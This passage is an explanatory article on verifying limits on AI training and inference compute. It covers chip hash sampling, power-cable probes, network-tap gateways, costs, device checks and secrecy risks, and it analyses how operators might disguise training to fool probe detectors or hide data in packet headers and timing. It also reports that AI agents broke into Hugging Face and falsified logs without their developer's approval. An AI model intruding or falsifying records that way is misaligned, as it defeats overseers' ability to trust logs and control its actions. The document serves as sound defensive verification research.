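Later, the inspector would choose chips at random and visit them or have them sent to a neutral site. She would check each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering. For every hash, the operator would have to provide the transcript of a run that produced the hashed slice. A slice contains millions or billions of numbers, so two different runs would practically never produce the same one. The matching transcript would show how much computing the run took and what data it used.

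An inspector can leave most chips unchecked, because finding one with evidence of a violation is enough. Suppose the limit on a training run is 2.56 × 10^24 operations, the amount Google used for its model PaLM, and an operator with 100,000 Nvidia H100s secretly trains to twice that. Snapshots from the first half would not show a violation, since the operator could have stopped at the limit. If the second half takes 30 days, it needs about 990 chips running at full speed. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will save at least one during the second half. Checking about 245 of the 100,000 chips a month then gives a 90% chance of finding a chip with such a snapshot. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, the second half would need about 2,470 chips, and checking 97 a month would give the same chance.

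Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors worldwide could detect runs of 10^25 operations among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The IAEA had about 280 inspectors in 2021. Epoch AI now counts about twice as many leading AI chips as Shavit assumed, which would roughly double the work.

Shavit also described difficulties with the scheme. Companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features it needs. The firmware can't easily distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Operators also have unlimited physical access to their own chips, which is generally enough to defeat the chips' protections, so the inspector has to look for damage and can't just collect the hashes remotely.

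Later designs have kept the random sampling and the hashes, and still require the operator to explain the hashes. Several have moved the recorder off the chip to a power or network cable, where the inspector can own it. Work also continues on recorders close to the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* mentions tamper-proof enclosures for whole chips and a memory component that would monitor its own traffic.

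### Whom each side has to trust

| Recorder | Whom the inspector has to trust | Can it go into existing data centres? | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log inside the chip | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Only on chips with the right security features | Design and calculation |
| The chip's own power and activity readings | The operator, whose software passes them on | Already there | Tests on nine types of chip |
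| Probe on the power cable | Her own device and whoever guards it | Yes, with access to each server | Laboratory tests on one chip |
| Tap on the network cable | Her own device and whoever guards it | Yes at the edge of the site, with more trouble inside | Parts in use elsewhere, complete design on paper |

A log inside the chip is the hardest option for rivals to accept, because American and Chinese inspectors would each have to trust a chip designer from the other country. In the 2026 working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya argues that researchers should largely give up on making complex chips that two rival states can both trust. Sabotage during manufacture can alter a chip's behaviour without adding any circuits, and even an electron microscope would hardly reveal it. Arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build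 electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

The chip's own readings cost nothing to collect, and Kimpson and colleagues cite a study that used them to recognise training with 98% accuracy. But they write that the tamper-resistant hardware and software needed to stop an operator from changing the readings before they reach an inspector do not yet exist. Without that protection, the inspector can't rely on the readings.

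A probe on the power cable can take readings from a chip without relying on the operator's software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded 930 five-second traces from one Nvidia H200 as it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their program distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models not used to develop it. The clearest sign of training came when the chip updated the model's weights.

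They then recorded 680 more traces of training in four disguises, which reduced the operator's training speed by 28% to 69%. For each disguise, they tested a detector that had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training in three cases, but only 48–88% in the fourth. Adding a rule that looks for the weight update raised the last figure to at least 98%. They wrote that rule with the fourth disguise in mind, so 48–88% is probably a better guide to how much training the detector would catch in a disguise nobody had thought of.

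The probe also poses a risk to the operator, because other researchers have used similar measurements to reconstruct a model's design. A slower probe might satisfy both sides. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one in every 256 of their measurements, the detector did almost as well. An agreement could fix the sampling rate at about that level, although someone would have to check how much a slow probe still reveals about the model's design.

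Installing probes also requires letting inspectors into the server rooms, probably with continuous monitoring on site. A probe records only what kind of work a chip did, so inspectors would need the underlying data to establish which model it trained or what a customer asked it.

### A fingerprint of everything that leaves

Baker and colleagues include network taps among their six layers of verification. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O*, by Naci Cankaya and co-authors, develops one version, the Secure Gateway Device. It would sit on the cables between a data centre and the outside world, and guards and inspectors would have to make sure that data had no other route in or out.

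Data travels in packets, each with a header that says where it should go. The gateway would overwrite the spare fields in the headers and send the packets on at fixed intervals, so that neither the headers nor the timing could carry a hidden message. It would need random numbers for this, and neither side would let the other choose them. Each side would therefore commit to a number before learning the other's, and the gateway would combine the two.

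The inspector's gateway would then hash the contents of each group of packets and send her only the hashes. A splitter on the cable to the inspector would give the operator an identical copy of everything she receives. The simplest splitter is two strands of glass fibre fused together, which either side can examine under a microscope. The operator could recompute the hashes from his own data and confirm that the gateway had sent nothing else. The two sides would not need a processor that both trust, because the inspector trusts her own and the operator can check its output.

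The operator keeps the data and a *manifest* that lists which jobs the hashes belong to. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and the chips send two answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash then covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the inspector challenges that hash, the operator must produce both answers and the prompts behind them. As with a mailbox declaration, he can no longer change the record by the time he learns which part she wants.

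In Cankaya's working draft, the operator would then bring the challenged data into a sealed facility inside the data centre, perhaps as small as three server racks. The facility would contain at least three separate computer systems, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party. Each would hash the data again, re-run the work and check it against the rules. If all the systems agreed, a short verdict would leave the facility on a cable that both sides could monitor. Otherwise, nothing would leave and an investigation would begin.

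Re-running AI work takes fast chips, which none of the parties fully trusts. Cankaya proposes pairing each fast chip with a very simple computer that its owner trusts. The simple computer gives the chip the inputs but not the result the operator declared, then compares the two results itself. A compromised chip therefore couldn't repeat the expected answer.

A tap at the edge suits inference best, because prompts constantly come in and answers go out. In training, the chips exchange data mainly with one another for weeks, and only the finished model has to leave. The paper acknowledges that its gateway would not directly prevent hidden work, but would make it hard to get the results out. Taps on the cables between chips would observe the work more directly. But those cables carry so much data that an inspector could record only random samples, and the shortest ones are copper, which a simple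 glass splitter can't tap. In some of Google's clusters, data can move among more than 9,000 chips before it reaches a cable that would be practical to tap.

### What 3,200 challenges would establish

By the paper's calculation, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of detecting misreporting in 0.1% of the records, however much traffic the data centre handles. The 96% comes from the formula for independent random draws, since 1 − 0.999^3,200 is about 0.96. An inspector who spread the challenges over 90 days would make about 36 a day.

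The 0.1% is a share of records, though, which can differ greatly from the share of computing. A chatbot that serves millions of people produces an enormous number of records, while a training run that occupies a tenth of the chips for a month may produce very few. An inspector checking for training would have to look at the large files separately and check that the declared work accounts for the chip-hours. The paper leaves that accounting to other methods, along with the search for undeclared data centres.

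The figure also leaves out false alarms. If 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 checks will find about three of them on average. If 0.1% of true records also fail the check, because of a software bug or a rounding difference, they'll add about three more alarms. An honest operator would then set off at least one false alarm in 96% of audits. The challenges are informative only if false alarms are much rarer than the violations the inspector is looking for.

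### Costs and tests so far

Taps at the edge would be cheap. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note by Cankaya from April 2026, estimates that the materials for a data centre with 200,000 chips would cost $885,000. This would buy about 150 programmable processors at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, enough for 100 times the traffic that the note calculates. xAI spent about $9.3 billion on its Colossus 1 data centre, so edge taps would add roughly 0.01% to that cost. Taps on the links to storage would add 0.3–0.5%, and taps on the optical links between chips would add 0.2–1.5%.

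Storing the data costs more than fingerprinting it. The gateway paper estimates that 100,000 chips serving customers at full capacity would send out 1,260 petabytes a year, and that the hard drives to store it would cost about €22.5 million. That is under 1% of the cost of such a data centre, even though the estimate deliberately assumes wasteful storage, with about 200 bytes of packaging for every token. None of these figures includes guards, inspectors or the sealed facility, which could easily cost more than the hardware.

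The main components already work elsewhere. The German stock exchange uses 60 tapping devices in Frankfurt to copy and time-stamp its network traffic. This is a good precedent for the engineering, because traders sometimes have reasons to hide what they did and regulators need complete records, but a weaker one for the trust problem, because the exchange only has to trust its own equipment. Researchers have also built a device that cleans packet headers at 100 gigabits a second, but it too was designed for an owner who trusts it.

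This does not show that the combination would work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* states that the set-up still needs empirical validation. Its software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries about 2,500 times as much. The paper estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

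In April, Cankaya called for pilots that would begin with inference only, and suggested that a small one could use off-the-shelf parts. The closest thing to a pilot in the working draft is work by Amodo Design, which also hosted the H200 in the power-probe tests. The company is studying how to fit taps into data centre networks and has run first experiments on wiping chips' memory. The evidence for power probes is more advanced because it comes from real measurements, though only on a single chip in a laboratory.

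### Checking the devices themselves

Inspectors would have to check taps and probes like any other recording device, and most of the checks have precedents in other fields.

| Check | What it could reveal | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| List of devices with serial numbers | A missing or swapped device | Nuclear fuel assemblies, exported computers |
| Random removal for laboratory examination | Changes inside the device | The IAEA's metal seals, which staff compare with earlier records when they come back |
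| Duplicate devices from different makers | A fault or sabotage in one of them | Aircraft, railways and spacecraft, though mainly against faults |
| Fault log | An unusual pattern of failures | Health records of IAEA cameras, availability records of power plant monitors |
| Visits to trace the cables | A connection that bypasses the tap | The pipes at Portsmouth, which inspectors checked at five random places per visit |

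Cankaya would have guards and sensors continuously watch the outer perimeter, the cables to the taps, who enters the data centre and which devices they touch. Inspectors would check other things at random, including the glass parts, any seals, and whether each device came from the expected maker. Parts that a laboratory can examine only by destroying them should be easy to swap, so that an inspector can choose one and take it away immediately.

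Random sampling works less well for these devices than for AI chips. If someone had altered ten of the 150 processors in Cankaya's estimate, an inspector would need to examine 31 to have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If only one had been altered, she would need to examine 135. A destructive examination also clears only the processor it destroys. But because there are only 150 processors, an inspector could replace them all over a year or two and examine the old ones, which would be impractical with 200,000 AI chips.

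Duplicate devices are more promising for hashes than for most measurements. A small discrepancy between two power meters means little, because even accurate meters always differ slightly. If neither of two taps on the same cable is faulty or tampered with, they must produce exactly the same hash, so any difference shows that something is wrong with at least one of them. The taps have to come from different makers with different suppliers, or both may have the same flaw.

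Power probes need a further check, because the software that interprets their readings can fail without anyone noticing. Kimpson set up one version of his detector with recordings that left out idle time at one stage and included it at another, a mistake that an honest inspector could make. The detector then missed all 188 bursts of hidden training, but it seemed to be working well because it raised no alarm on permitted work. Testing the detector on known training exposes such a failure. The faulty detector flagged 0.17% of this training, while a sound one flagged 100%. Inspectors would want to repeat the test regularly, on dates the operator can't predict.

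### One per cent unrecorded

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, and its recorders work 99% of the time over 90 days. The chips have 216 million chip-hours in that period, so 2.16 million go unrecorded. For chips that can do 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour, at an MFU of 40%, that leaves room for

2.16 million × 3.6 × 10^18 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations

This is more than Google used to train PaLM, and well above the strictest proposed limit on a training run. A power plant whose monitor worked 99% of the time would be in the best tier of the US rules on missing data.

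The danger depends on how the missing time is distributed. If each recorder stops for a few minutes at scattered times, the gaps would be very hard to use for a large training run, which needs many chips working together. If all the recorders stop for the same 21.6 hours, or the same 1,000 chips go unrecorded for the whole 90 days, a complete run could fit in the gap. An agreement should limit the longest gap and the number of chips that can be unrecorded at once, as well as the total unrecorded time.

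A second recorder on every chip would greatly reduce the amount of work an operator could hide. If each recorder fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both are off only 0.01% of the time, and the operator could hide at most about 3 × 10^22 operations. But two recorders on the same power supply will often fail together. If even a tenth of the failures affect both, the maximum rises to about 3 × 10^23.

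Unlike a camera or a meter, a gateway at the edge stops traffic when it fails, because it has to forward every packet. The chips could go on computing, but their results could not leave by that route, and the operator could not serve customers. Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 chips earns about $100,000 a day, so an operator of 100,000 chips would lose about $35 million in 21.6 hours without a connection. The operator would therefore have a strong reason to keep the gateway running, but also a reason to ask for an emergency bypass. The inspector could hardly accept that unless the bypass had its own tap.

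After a gap in the record, the inspector might at least make sure that the machine keeps nothing from that period. In the working draft, Cankaya suggests filling the machine's memory with random data that the inspector supplies, then asking for random pieces of it and timing the answers. If the answers are correct and fast enough, her data fills the memory and leaves no room for anything else. This would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their disks. It could destroy the results of any unrecorded work, though she would not learn what the chips had been doing. The hard part is making sure that the answers come from that machine and not from another one nearby, and Cankaya knows of no demonstration of this over a data centre's network.

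### Keeping the operator's secrets

An operator would let a rival's equipment into a building that holds his models and his customers' messages. The hashes reveal almost nothing if each covers enough text. If a hash covered a single token, the inspector could hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary and see which one matched. With a specialised chip that computes 200 trillion hashes a second, she could guess meaningful passages of up to about seven tokens within a month. The gateway paper therefore recommends packing at least ten tokens together or hashing many packets at once.

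The sealed facility is the greater risk, because the inspector's own computers would handle the operator's data there. Cankaya points out that a small leak of unrecorded data from the main data centre may not matter much to the inspector, since useful results are usually large, whereas a leak of even a few bits from the sealed facility could harm the operator. Putting a sealed facility in every data centre would avoid moving any secrets but would leave many facilities to guard. A single shared facility would be easier to guard, but the data would have to be sent there.

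The leak might be larger than that. The gateway paper estimates that if re-running can reproduce the chips' answers only approximately, a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could in the worst case leak 40 megabits a second inside answers that look legitimate. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would leak out in under three days. The remedy is to reproduce the answers exactly, but opinions differ on how practical that is. The designers point out that much inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that does so for a leading model with little loss of speed. The objection is that every component has to behave this way, including other companies' programs, and that any update can break it. For inference, the designers seem to have the stronger case. Training is harder, and Cankaya's own demonstration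 of exact re-running covered only inference on a small model.

Operators could avoid the sealed room with a *zero-knowledge proof*, a mathematical method of proving that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the data. These proofs are slow to produce, but an inspector who samples answers at random needs few of them. In one experiment that Cankaya cites, an Nvidia A100 took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. By Cankaya's calculation, 100 such chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them succeeded, the inspector could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of a 200,000-chip fleet's answers broke the rules. A model 100 times as large would probably need ten times as many chips. The proofs also use whole numbers and don't reproduce the rounding in AI chips, so the proven result may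 not exactly match the original answer.

### Fault or cheating

An operator may be unable to produce the data behind a challenged hash because he deleted it to hide something or because a disk failed. The working draft treats missing data, or data that doesn't match its hash, as a failed challenge, whatever the reason. That is strict but reasonable, because hashes match exactly or not at all, and the operator can protect himself by keeping two copies. If re-running gives a different answer, or the three systems in the sealed room disagree, Cankaya would investigate before drawing a conclusion, because the set-up may be at fault.

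For frequent faults, an inspector can use statistics to check whether an operator reports more than expected. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training a model on 16,384 H100s, or about one for every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would have about 4,300 failures in 90 days, and chance alone would seldom move the total by more than 200. An extra 200 would therefore look suspicious to an inspector who knew the normal rate exactly, but one who knew it only to within 20% could miss more than 800. A year or two of honest operation would show the normal rate more precisely and make the fault log much more useful, which is an argument for installing the devices well before an agreement depends on them.

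The inspector's equipment can also cause faults, perhaps by design. Each time her system in the sealed room blocks a verdict by disagreeing, the disagreement could pass her one bit of information. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree on a limit for such faults, with an investigation if either side exceeds it.

Judgements about content are the weakest part. Cankaya would use AI programs as inspectors to decide, for example, whether an answer helped someone plan a fraud, and expects a full system to screen millions of jobs a day. If such a program wrongly flagged one job in 1,000, every million jobs would produce 1,000 false alarms. People would soon stop taking alarms seriously and would miss real violations. This would also undermine the case for light sampling, which relies on the cheater's fear that a single detection will expose him. He has much less to fear if the inspector dismisses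 most alarms. Rules with exact answers, such as a list of permitted models, are far less prone to this problem.

The designs are built around two human opponents, but an AI agent might also falsify records without either side's approval. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 falsified logs without their developer's approval. A treaty penalty might not deter such an agent. It could rewrite a server's log, but not the hashes that an inspector already holds, so the tap would still give her reliable evidence, which might surprise the operator as much as her.

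Cankaya concedes that finding the cause of a failed challenge is an unsolved problem. In the draft, Cankaya calls for tests to establish the usual causes of false alarms, and for an agreed procedure in which the operator discloses more at each step until the cause is clear, but does not specify the steps. The first ones could follow the example of British Columbia's fishery, where a skipper who fails an audit may have to pay for a full review whether or not he lied. An operator who failed a challenge could pay for a larger sample from the same week, a replacement for the suspect device and a visit to trace its cables. These steps would provide several more chances to catch a dishonest operator, at the price of some money and a few days of disruption for an honest one.
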